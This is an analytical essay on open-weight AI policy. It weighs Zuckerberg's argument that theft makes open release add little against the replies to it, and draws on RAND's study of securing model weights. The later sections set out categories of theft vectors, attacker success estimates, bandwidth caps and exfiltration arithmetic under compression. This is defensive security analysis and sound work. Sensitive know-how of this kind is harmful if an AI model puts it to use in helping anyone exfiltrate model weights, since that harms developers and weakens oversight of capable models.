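# Stolen Weights and Open Weights: Does the Risk of Theft Weaken the Case Against Open Release?

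## Model weights and the four ways a model's capabilities spread

An artificial intelligence (AI) model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that encode its capabilities. A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, has billions or even trillions of them. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a service. People who disagree about publishing weights also disagree about how much it matters that someone may steal unpublished weights anyway.

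### What weights are and why a copy works

Training begins with a network of simple arithmetic operations whose weights have arbitrary values. A program feeds the network text, and the network predicts the next token (a fragment of a word). The program compares this prediction with the token that follows in the text, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, and usually some further training on conversations and tasks, the developer stops training and the weights stay fixed.

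Nearly all of a model's cost comes from producing its weights. The American research organisation RAND (2024) focused a study of AI security on weights because they combine the computing power, data and improvements in method that go into a model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Copying a model's weights costs much less than training the model. Weights are ordinary files on disk, and copying them reproduces every digit and leaves the original in place. With the same input, software and settings, the copy computes the same output as the original, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

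Someone with a copy of the weights can also run the model without any contact with the company that trained it. Running a trained model, called inference, means passing an input through the network's arithmetic with the weights unchanged. RAND names only two other things the holder needs. One is computing power for inference, whose cost RAND put in 2024 at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The other is the architecture, which is the layout of the network that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because it takes up far less space, many more employees have to know it, and an attacker might infer it from the structure of the weights.

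### How large the files are

The size of a model on disk is roughly the number of its parameters (for practical purposes, its weights) multiplied by the bytes that each one occupies. Llama-3-405B, an open model that Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common format, the sum is:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes = 810 gigabytes

Large models of 2026 have several times as many parameters but often store each one more compactly. According to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open model from a Chinese company, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and keeps its weights in a 4-bit format. At half a byte per parameter, that comes to 1.4 terabytes (1,400 gigabytes). The files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, total 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. The difference probably comes from the scaling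 factors that such formats store alongside the weights, and from parts of the model that Moonshot kept at higher precision.

The size of a model's weights depends heavily on the format used to store them. At two bytes per parameter, K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes. Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, puts its predecessor Kimi K2, which has one trillion parameters, at 958.52 gigabytes, or about one byte per parameter. K3 has 2.8 times as many parameters as K2 but takes up only 1.6 times the space.

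K3 also uses 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, because its network consists largely of 896 separate blocks, called experts, and it uses only 16 of them at a time. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, since the next token may need different experts and a working copy therefore has to include them all.

### The four routes

In an *open release* the developer deliberately publishes the weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights, while the training data and methods usually stay private. A licence may set conditions. Moonshot AI's K3 licence lets anyone run, modify and redistribute the model, but a company that sells access to language models must first reach a separate agreement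 for commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months. These terms are legal conditions, and nothing in the files enforces them. Release is also permanent. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that people can pass copies on and run them on private systems where no one can monitor or withdraw them.

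*Private theft* also gives people an exact copy, but far fewer of them. An actor such as an intelligence service, a criminal group or an employee takes the weights without permission and keeps them or shares them with only a few partners. Since the original files stay in place, the developer may not find out for a long time, or at all.

A *public leak* occurs when anyone can download weights that the developer meant to restrict. The leaker may be an outside thief or someone who had legitimate access. The public gets much the same access as it would from an open release, except that the developer did not choose it and no licence covers it. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

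*Distillation* imitates a model without copying its weights. Someone sends the model a large number of requests, collects the answers and trains another model on them. How closely the second model imitates the first depends on the answers collected and on the model being trained. The original model's developer handles every request but may not know what the requests are for. In *Anthropic Finally Answered the Open Weights Letter*, Gupta reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has acknowledged that his industry can usually identify the accounts behind such a campaign only after much of the damage is done.

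| Route | What the recipient gets | Who gets it | Whether the developer knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Exact copy | Anyone | Yes, by its own decision |
| Private theft | Exact copy | The thief and perhaps a few partners | Possibly never |
| Public leak | Exact copy | Anyone who finds the files | Usually, once the files circulate |
| Distillation | Imitation | Whoever collects enough outputs | It handles the requests but may recognise their purpose late |

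One route can lead to another. A private theft becomes a public leak if the thief posts the files, and a developer that has distilled a closed model can openly release the imitation's weights.

### Closed and open models in late 2026

The strongest models are closed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of their leading systems. A May 2026 comparison by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as "API access". An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Meta's Muse Spark has the same label, although Meta published the weights of its earlier Llama models.

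These companies also offer some open models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* lists OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the developers that do. Their open models tend to be weaker than the ones they sell. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 as a service two days later. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 and GPT-5 scores 150.0.

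Chinese developers led open release for most of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*. DeepSeek published V4-Pro in April, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.2 in June. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, during a public dispute over open models in which K3 became a standard example. Moonshot first offered K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, only through its own service, from 23 October. It released the full weights on 4 November, according to CafeF's Vietnamese report *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026). K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same number as K3.

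A developer's nationality is only a rough guide to whether it releases weights. Alibaba has published many Qwen models, but Epoch's table lists Qwen 3.6 Plus as API access. The French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4 in the same week that Moonshot released its model's weights, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. The American companies Nvidia and Reflection have also released open models for businesses. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), a survey of new releases from October, covers another version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash alongside a batch of American models and describes Western open models as striking back.

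### How far open models lag

The lead time is the number of months between when a capability appears in a closed model and when it appears in an openly available one. Epoch estimates that it averages four months for general capability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. The lag for each day is the time since that date.

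That test is lenient towards open models. ECI scores carry some error, so Epoch recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch gives two more reasons why four months may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public test results, and closed laboratories sometimes do not release their most capable systems.

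A four-month lag means that the best open model performs about as well as the best closed model did four months earlier, not that open models will match the current leader in another four months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with another composite score, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. In mid-June, GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Besides the lag in time, Epoch reports an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

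Individual capabilities can take much longer to spread than the average lag suggests. Epoch AI had earlier calculated an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. But *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and that the first to do so was Llama-3-405B.

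AISI's figure of four to seven months covers only cyber capabilities. The lower end comes from 70 short tasks in fields such as reverse engineering and finding software vulnerabilities. They range from tasks suited to a technically minded non-expert to tasks that require more than ten years' experience, and AISI gave each model five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed its closed equivalent by five months.

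For the upper end, AISI used simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack on its own. One of them, a corporate network of about 20 machines, requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on this network as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the leading cyber models even when it was released. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer such networks and they contain no active defenders.

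AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. It warns against assuming this trend will continue. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it has recorded, and the open models in its comparison match systems from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open model on cyber tasks at its release, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that when the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

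In the latest measurement, from October 2026, Epoch placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed frontier on a version of its index for cyber capabilities, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. GLM-5.3 was by then the top open model on that version. The lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two organisations used different tests, so the higher figure does not establish that the lag is growing again.

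## The argument that theft makes open release add little

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter he published on 23 July 2024. Meta released Llama 3.1, including the 405-billion-parameter version, the same day. Zuckerberg was arguing against legal limits on which models a company like Meta could publish. TIME reported that lawmakers were then considering bills that would have imposed such limits, including California's SB 1047.

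### What Zuckerberg wrote

The theft argument takes up a short passage about China. Some people, Zuckerberg writes, want American companies to close their models so that China cannot have them. In his view this "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies", a line that the South China Morning Post's *Meta’s Zuckerberg puts faith in open-source AI to maintain US lead* quotes. He gives three reasons. America's adversaries are "great at espionage", stealing models that fit on a thumb drive "is relatively easy", and most technology companies are far from secure enough to prevent it. (The largest Llama 3.1 would fit on a one-terabyte drive.)

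He then predicts that if every developer kept its weights private, the most likely outcome is that a few big companies and America's geopolitical adversaries would have the leading models, while startups, universities and small businesses would miss out. He adds that closed development makes it more likely that the United States will not lead at all. He wants an open ecosystem in which American companies work closely with their government and its allies to keep "a sustainable first-mover advantage". So he expects the United States to stay ahead by moving faster, even though China could download everything that Meta publishes.

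Zuckerberg also makes an argument about criminals and other small groups that doesn't depend on theft. Governments and large institutions have more computing power, so he expects them to keep small bad actors in check as long as everyone has similar generations of models.

Complaints about the laboratories' security were already common among investors who favoured open models. In March 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thought American AI laboratories were badly protected. The article compared them with the Manhattan Project, from which Soviet spies stole secrets for their own atomic bomb.

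### The argument in four premises

Zuckerberg did not number his steps, but the argument needs four premises:

1. Capable states will obtain the weights of the leading closed models.
2. Those states are the actors that matter most for the harm a release could do.
3. What a state gets by theft is as useful to it as what it would get from a release.
4. Keeping the weights closed has costs for everyone else, including startups, universities and the American lead.

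If all four hold, open release adds little harm and much benefit.

The first and fourth are close to Zuckerberg's words. He doesn't state the third, but he lists adversaries alongside big companies as "having access to leading models" and doesn't distinguish between a thief's copy and the owner's. The second rests partly on his argument that large institutions can use their computing power to restrain small actors, which would leave hostile states as the main danger.

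A little arithmetic shows how much the first and third premises have to carry. Let *h* be the harm that a state could do with a released model, *p* the probability that it would otherwise have stolen the weights, and *u* the usefulness of the stolen copy as a fraction of the released one's. The harm that release adds through that state is then

*h* × (1 − *p* × *u*)

If theft is certain and the stolen copy is just as useful, *p* and *u* are both 1 and release adds nothing. To take invented numbers, if the chance of theft is 90 per cent and the copy is equally useful, release adds 10 per cent of *h*. If the copy is only half as useful, release adds 55 per cent. Zuckerberg calls theft "relatively easy", but the argument requires it to be nearly certain. A state might fail, succeed a year late or spend its effort elsewhere.

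The formula also shows why the argument needs the second premise. For an actor who cannot steal weights, *p* is zero, so release adds all of *h*.

### The stronger claim that everyone will get the weights

People sometimes claim more broadly that dangerous people of every kind will obtain powerful models whatever developers do. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* reports a version of this claim from the 2026 dispute over open models, the slogan "when AI is outlawed, only outlaws will have AI". People who use the slogan argue that bad actors will get open models regardless, and that good actors can use these models to defend themselves.

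In 2024, Zuckerberg predicted that keeping models closed would leave the leading ones with a few companies and some hostile states. He did not claim that closed weights would reach everyone, and that claim would conflict with his prediction.

If the broader claim were true, release would add little for any actor, and the argument would be stronger because nobody would need to show that states matter most. But the broader claim also needs more evidence. A spy agency that steals weights has good reason to keep them to itself, so theft by states does not put them in the hands of criminals. Criminals would get access only if someone leaked the files publicly or another developer published a comparable model of its own. An American restriction would not stop Moonshot from publishing Kimi models, for example, so the public would still have capable open models. Publishing a stronger American model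 could still add something, since the public would otherwise have to wait for an open model to catch up.

### The first replies

Andrea Miotti, who runs the AI safety group Control AI, gave TIME the best-known reply. He said Zuckerberg admits that hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, "but his solution is to just give it to them for free". Miotti accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and disputes the third. Even a state that is sure to succeed has to commit money, agents and time to a theft and may get caught, none of which applies to downloading open weights. His remark also suggests that developers could respond to easy theft by making models harder to steal. In that case, the first premise describes a choice that companies have made and could reverse.

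Just Security, a website on law and security policy, answers the objection that open source hands American technology to China and other competitors for free. It argues that Chinese firms can easily extract knowledge from closed models by processing their outputs. This reply saves the first premise by replacing theft with distillation, but it weakens the third, because distillation yields only an imitation of the original model.

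Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, rejected the first premise in an essay that same month, though he was not answering Zuckerberg. Pablo Chavez, formerly head of public policy at Google Cloud, compared the two essays for the newsletter ChinaTalk. In his reading, Altman thinks the United States and its allies can still protect their AI infrastructure from Chinese intrusion, whereas Zuckerberg assumes that Chinese actors are already inside and that the only course is to keep moving faster. Chavez points out that each position suits the company behind it, since OpenAI sells access to its models and has to protect them, while Meta mainly uses AI in its own products and does not want to depend on a supplier.

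a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026), a podcast summary from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, contains a more sweeping version of the first premise. According to the summary, keeping secrets at Google and OpenAI "was always a delusion" because the companies employ so many Chinese nationals. That is poor evidence for the premise. The nationality of a company's staff does not show that any of them took anything, and knowledge that an employee carries in memory is a different thing from a file of weights.

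Two of the replies in TIME bear on the second premise, although both speakers were answering Zuckerberg's argument about computing power. Miotti said that attackers need to succeed only once while defenders must succeed every time, and that a virus can kill within days while a treatment may take years to deploy. If so, a small group with modest hardware could do serious damage before any larger institution stopped it, and states would not be the only actors that matter. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, objected that large actors are not all benevolent, and expected the most authoritarian states to use models like Llama to entrench their power. He thought AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation were most dangerous for countries with young institutions and few resources. Chaudhry did not discuss theft, but many authoritarian governments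 are far less able than China to spy on American companies, so release may give them a model that they could not have stolen.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepted the fourth premise's claim about ordinary users but rejected its claim about American leadership. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, he judged the release good for everyday purposes and the model too weak to be dangerous. But he expected its main practical use to be in training other models, which would help developers who were behind, including America's rivals. He called the argument that open release helps the United States against China "essentially gaslighting". Zuckerberg's letter does not fully answer this objection. Chinese developers can build on a published American model just as American ones can, and the only reasons Zuckerberg gives for expecting Americans to gain more are their talent for open innovation and their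 head start.

A reader who commented on Chavez's article raised a doubt that seems to concern the third premise. The reader wrote that having the weights lets someone skip the expensive training but does not supply a high-end computing cluster, the surrounding software or the knowledge needed for the next advance. These limits are a reason to value weights less whether they are stolen or released, so they count against the third premise only where a public release supplies something that a thief would lack. A release does not supply a computing cluster, but it may well bring working software and advice from other users.

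### Meta's caution and Brooks's defence

Zuckerberg had never promised to publish everything. He said on a podcast in 2024 that a significant change in capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model (Nolan, 2025). On 30 July 2025, a year after the Llama letter, he wrote a similar caveat in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*. He said that superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in all areas, would "raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

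This short essay does not mention China, espionage or theft, so Zuckerberg neither repeated nor withdrew the 2024 argument. But its caution is hard to reconcile with that argument. If hostile states are the actors that matter most and will take the weights anyway, withholding a model prevents little harm. Withholding makes sense as a safety measure if theft is less certain than the letter suggested, or if some of the danger comes from people who could not steal the model. Meta may also have had commercial reasons for withholding models. Nolan notes that publishing a powerful model lets rivals copy and adapt the technology.

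Ben Brooks objected to the change a month later. Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, once led public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss while keeping the stronger GPT-5 closed, and Meta had delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) described an emerging consensus that companies should publish models behind the frontier and keep their best ones closed. Brooks thought this would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a handful of firms, which he called digital feudalism.

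Brooks made a much fuller case for the fourth premise. With the weights, an auditor can look for hidden faults, a hospital or public agency can adapt a model to its own work, and a small business can run one without showing its data to the developer. Brooks counted more than 140,000 derivatives of Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. He also argued that regulators should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Regulators could require outside testing before release where necessary.

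Brooks does not use the theft argument, and one of his concessions conflicts with it. He accepts that closed models are harder to misuse, because the developer can monitor customers, stop them from retraining the model for dangerous purposes and cut off unauthorised users such as the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Cutting off an army's account achieves little if that army already has a stolen copy, so Brooks is assuming that closure can keep a model from at least one capable state.

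In August 2025, he relied instead on the claim that even the best models of the time gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The jump in cyber capability that AISI measured in closed models in April 2026 makes that claim harder to rely on, at least for hacking.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's answer

In 2024 the worry was that American weights would reach China. By July 2026 the dispute had shifted, and American officials were considering whether to restrict Chinese open models, after Kimi K3 came close to the performance of the leading American systems at a fraction of the cost. The theft argument has little bearing on that question, because the developers of those models already release the weights. Chavez had remarked in 2024 that neither Altman nor Zuckerberg discussed China's growing open-source community.

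The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its signatories include Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon. Google and OpenAI at first abstained but signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Most of the letter concerns the benefits in the fourth premise: wider access, more competition and customers who control their own data and models. The signatories acknowledge "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights once it releases them and modified versions are hard to trace. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find faults in open models.

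The signatories come closest to the theft argument when they write that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". This overlaps with the argument's first premise, but they mention breaches to show that closed models carry their own risks and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They do not claim that hostile states will get the weights anyway, or that publishing them would therefore add little.

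Anthropic did not sign the letter. Critics, including the White House AI adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety concerns to protect its business. On the Monday after the letter, Anthropic published a reply in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and thought that banning American businesses from using them would be pointless as a safety measure because they are unlikely to be the bad actors.

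Amodei agrees with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter that hostile states matter most. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. He thinks this danger does not depend on whether the models are open, and suggests that the worst one might be trained in secret for China's army and security services. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, pursuing aims their developers did not intend. He thinks open models may carry more risk here, because safeguards are very difficult to apply to them. This second fear counts against premise 2, because many people who might misuse a model could not steal one.

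He proposes three measures:

- The United States should keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and stop the smuggling of chips.
- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

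The list does not include better protection for weights. Amodei quotes Vice President Vance's warning that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI", but does not use it to argue for or against closing models. He does dispute the signatories' belief that wide access favours defenders. His example, which resembles Miotti's from 2024, is that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while the defence would take years.

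### Zuckerberg's August 2026 essay

Two weeks later, on 10 August, Zuckerberg announced in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that the company would resume publishing some models, and that its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta was opening the weights of a new model, Muse Glimmer, and would follow with a version of Muse Spark 1.2.

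The essay is about 6,500 words long and does not repeat the claim that spies will take closed models anyway. Zuckerberg's main argument is now about the balance of power. He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and he wants as many people as possible to have AI systems that check one another. In a modified version of his 2024 argument about computing power, he says that defenders will get more out of the same models because they have more hardware, and that in some cases they will have better models too. Like Amodei, he supports controls on chip exports and opposes restrictions on foreign open models, but he differs from Amodei in defending distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

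Zuckerberg still believes that competitors copy innovations within months, but he considers even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". He also proposes that laboratories give the American government unfinished versions of new models so that it can repair critical systems before the public gets access. If a hostile state can easily steal a model before its release, as the 2024 letter suggested, both the lead and the repairs lose much of their value.

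## How weights are stolen and how security raises the cost

The theft argument assumes that capable states will obtain the weights of the leading closed models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study cited earlier for training costs, is the fullest public account of what such a theft involves. It lists the ways of stealing weights, estimates which attackers could use each one and recommends defences.

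### How RAND listed the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government specialists in information security, six people from the security industry, four former employees of AI companies and two experts on insider threats.

From these interviews and a review of published work, the researchers identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. Most had already succeeded in a real attack on some computer system. For a few, either several experts reported cases that had never become public, or most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to emerge.

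The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- misusing someone's credentials
- undermining the system that controls access
- bypassing the main defences, for instance through a less secure copy of the data
- attacks specific to AI software
- reaching isolated networks or intercepting signals
- entering buildings or handling equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, planting or coercing people

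Most of these are ordinary methods of crime and espionage, and only one category, which includes distillation, is particular to AI. RAND warns that strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, guarding one server well achieves little if another copy of the weights is on a badly guarded server.

### Five classes of attacker

Nevo and colleagues compare attackers by sorting their operations into five classes of operational capacity (OC). The people, time and money in each row are rough upper limits for a single operation.

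| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million |
| OC4 | Intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups in standard operations | 100 people, one year | $10 million |
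| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

RAND groups insiders with crime syndicates in OC3 because defending against either takes about the same investment. The grouping is awkward, since a disgruntled researcher has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access to sensitive systems.

The difference between OC4 and OC5 matters for the theft argument because "a hostile state" can mean either. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A state is therefore a much more dangerous opponent if stealing a model is among its highest priorities than if it merely wants the model.

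The experts then scored how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector, from 1 (up to a 20 per cent chance) to 5 (more than 80 per cent). The table gives scores for three vectors to show how much they depend on the attacker. The last row gives the number of vectors, out of all 38, that scored 4 or 5.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
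| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Placing an agent on the staff | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |
| Vectors with at least a 60% chance | 0 | 2 | 13 | 18 | 29 |

Almost anyone has a fair chance of tricking an employee, but only states have much chance of placing an agent. Nevo and colleagues give nine attack vectors the lowest score for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and a higher one for OC5, although they count eight in their text.

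Security can therefore stop weaker attackers even when it cannot stop the strongest. If a developer makes its staff hard to trick, most amateurs have few options left. A criminal group can still look for an unknown flaw or bribe someone. Once the developer has dealt with those dangers too, the remaining attackers are mainly states, which can place people inside the company or get past its guards.

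The scores assume a victim with the basic protection of an average technology company, so they describe what attackers can do against weak defences. Success means only that the attack brings the thief closer to the weights, and a full theft may need several such steps. But many attempts together are more likely to succeed than one.

The scores are also rough summaries of opinion, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about states. RAND thinks the scores may understate the threat, since several of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

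RAND also explains why money is a poor measure of what a state gives up to steal weights. A criminal may have to buy or develop a tool, whereas an intelligence service often has one already and pays little to reuse it. The risk of exposure may matter more to the service, because a victim who discovers the tool can make it useless against other targets.

### Five levels of security

RAND matches the attacker classes with five security levels (SL). A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs, one at SL3 can probably stop crime syndicates and insiders, and one at SL4 can probably stop most standard state operations. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as the level at which someone could plausibly claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

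The researchers list the measures they consider the minimum for each security level. They generally introduce a measure against an attack vector at the first level whose attackers score above the bottom of the scale for that vector. Each level also requires everything in the levels below it. The lists are guidance, not a formal standard, but companies could use them to make their own safety policies more specific.

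Higher levels also require more independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each layer. The attacker would then get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four about 6 per cent and eight about 0.4 per cent. Ten separate attempts against four layers would succeed at least once 48 per cent of the time, so repeated attempts can undo much of the gain. These figures also assume that the layers are independent, and an administrator who can switch off several of them reduces their effective number.

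### The main defences

Keeping fewer copies of the weights gives thieves fewer targets. At SL2 a developer stores weights only on servers, never on laptops, and tracks the copies on its network. At SL3 it keeps them in a few centrally managed locations. Only 20 people may make copies, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each one.

The experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a model cannot be secure unless that number is reduced to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

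*Restricted interfaces.* At SL3, even authorised researchers work through software that limits what they can take away. One version accepts only approved operations, such as sending in text and receiving the model's answer. A second lets researchers run any code but limits how much data comes out. A third gives them free access in a sealed room, on computers with no outside connection. According to RAND, many existing methods, including popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals, fail this requirement because they give full access to the weights.

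Weights are unusually large compared with other data worth stealing, so a cap on outgoing data can make copying them very slow while barely affecting ordinary work. RAND suggests that an approved researcher might receive 1 gigabyte of output a month. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model. RAND would also limit the number of accounts to perhaps 50. A thief who controlled all of them would need 20 months.

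Encryption protects weights in storage and while they move between machines, but a computer normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing keeps them encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the machine still cannot read them. It was one of only two security measures on which RAND found overwhelming agreement among its experts. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology feasible in the near term but not yet ready for production.

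A developer at SL3 guards against insiders by checking the background of every employee and screening those with access to the weights every six months. At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code. SL4 adds occasional tests of employees' integrity. Training colleagues to report suspicious behaviour may also help. RAND cites a US defence department report which found that, in almost 40 per cent of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, people had noticed something worrying before the arrest.

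### How long it takes to move the file

A thief who has reached the weights over a network still has to get them out. The time that takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at 100 megabits a second, a speed that many homes have:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 100,000,000 bits per second = 80,000 seconds ≈ 22 hours

If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes a day leave the system, the sum becomes:

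1,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 100 days

The cap has no effect on someone who walks out with a disk, which is one reason the higher levels also include guards and searches for unauthorised devices.

Compression shortens both times. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, if they accept the expense of repairing the model afterwards. On those figures the one-terabyte model would leave much sooner:

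| Limit on outgoing data | Full size | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 83 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |

There is good reason to doubt that the right-hand column applies to a leading model. Brown and colleagues tested restored models of only 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test where guessing scores about 25 per cent. At roughly sixteenfold compression, the smaller model's score fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 per cent. The larger model, which got much less retraining, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at slightly milder compression. The most extreme ratios come from measuring how closely the compressed numbers of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and nobody ran a full evaluation of that model after compression.

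The ratios also assume that the original model uses 16 bits per parameter, while Kimi K3 uses only 4. Sixteenfold compression reduces a 16-bit model to 1 bit per parameter. Reducing K3 to 1 bit would shrink it only fourfold, from 1.4 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, which would still take 35 days to transfer under the daily 10-gigabyte cap.

Even so, a developer that bases its cap on the full file size will overestimate its protection. In 2024, RAND advised developers to assume that the effective size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, partly because a fraction of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. If the effective size is ten times smaller, the thief who controls 50 researchers' accounts would need two months instead of 20.

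A long transfer protects the weights only if someone may notice it. Brown and colleagues use a simple formula, in which *p* is the chance of detection on any day and *T* the number of days the theft takes:

probability of success = (1 − *p*)^*T*

If the defender has a 1 per cent chance of noticing each day, a 100-day theft succeeds 37 per cent of the time and a six-day theft 94 per cent. At the 0.1 per cent daily chance that Brown and colleagues assume, the 100-day theft succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so the cap alone would do little to prevent theft. The lower figure may be realistic for state attackers, since RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go undiscovered for years.

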